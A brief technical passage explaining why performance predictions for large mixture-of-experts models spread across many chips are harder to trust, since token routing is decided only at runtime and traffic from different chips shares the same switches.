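Predictions for a large model on many chips would be harder to trust. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token's destination isn't known until the model runs, and traffic from different chips shares the same switches.
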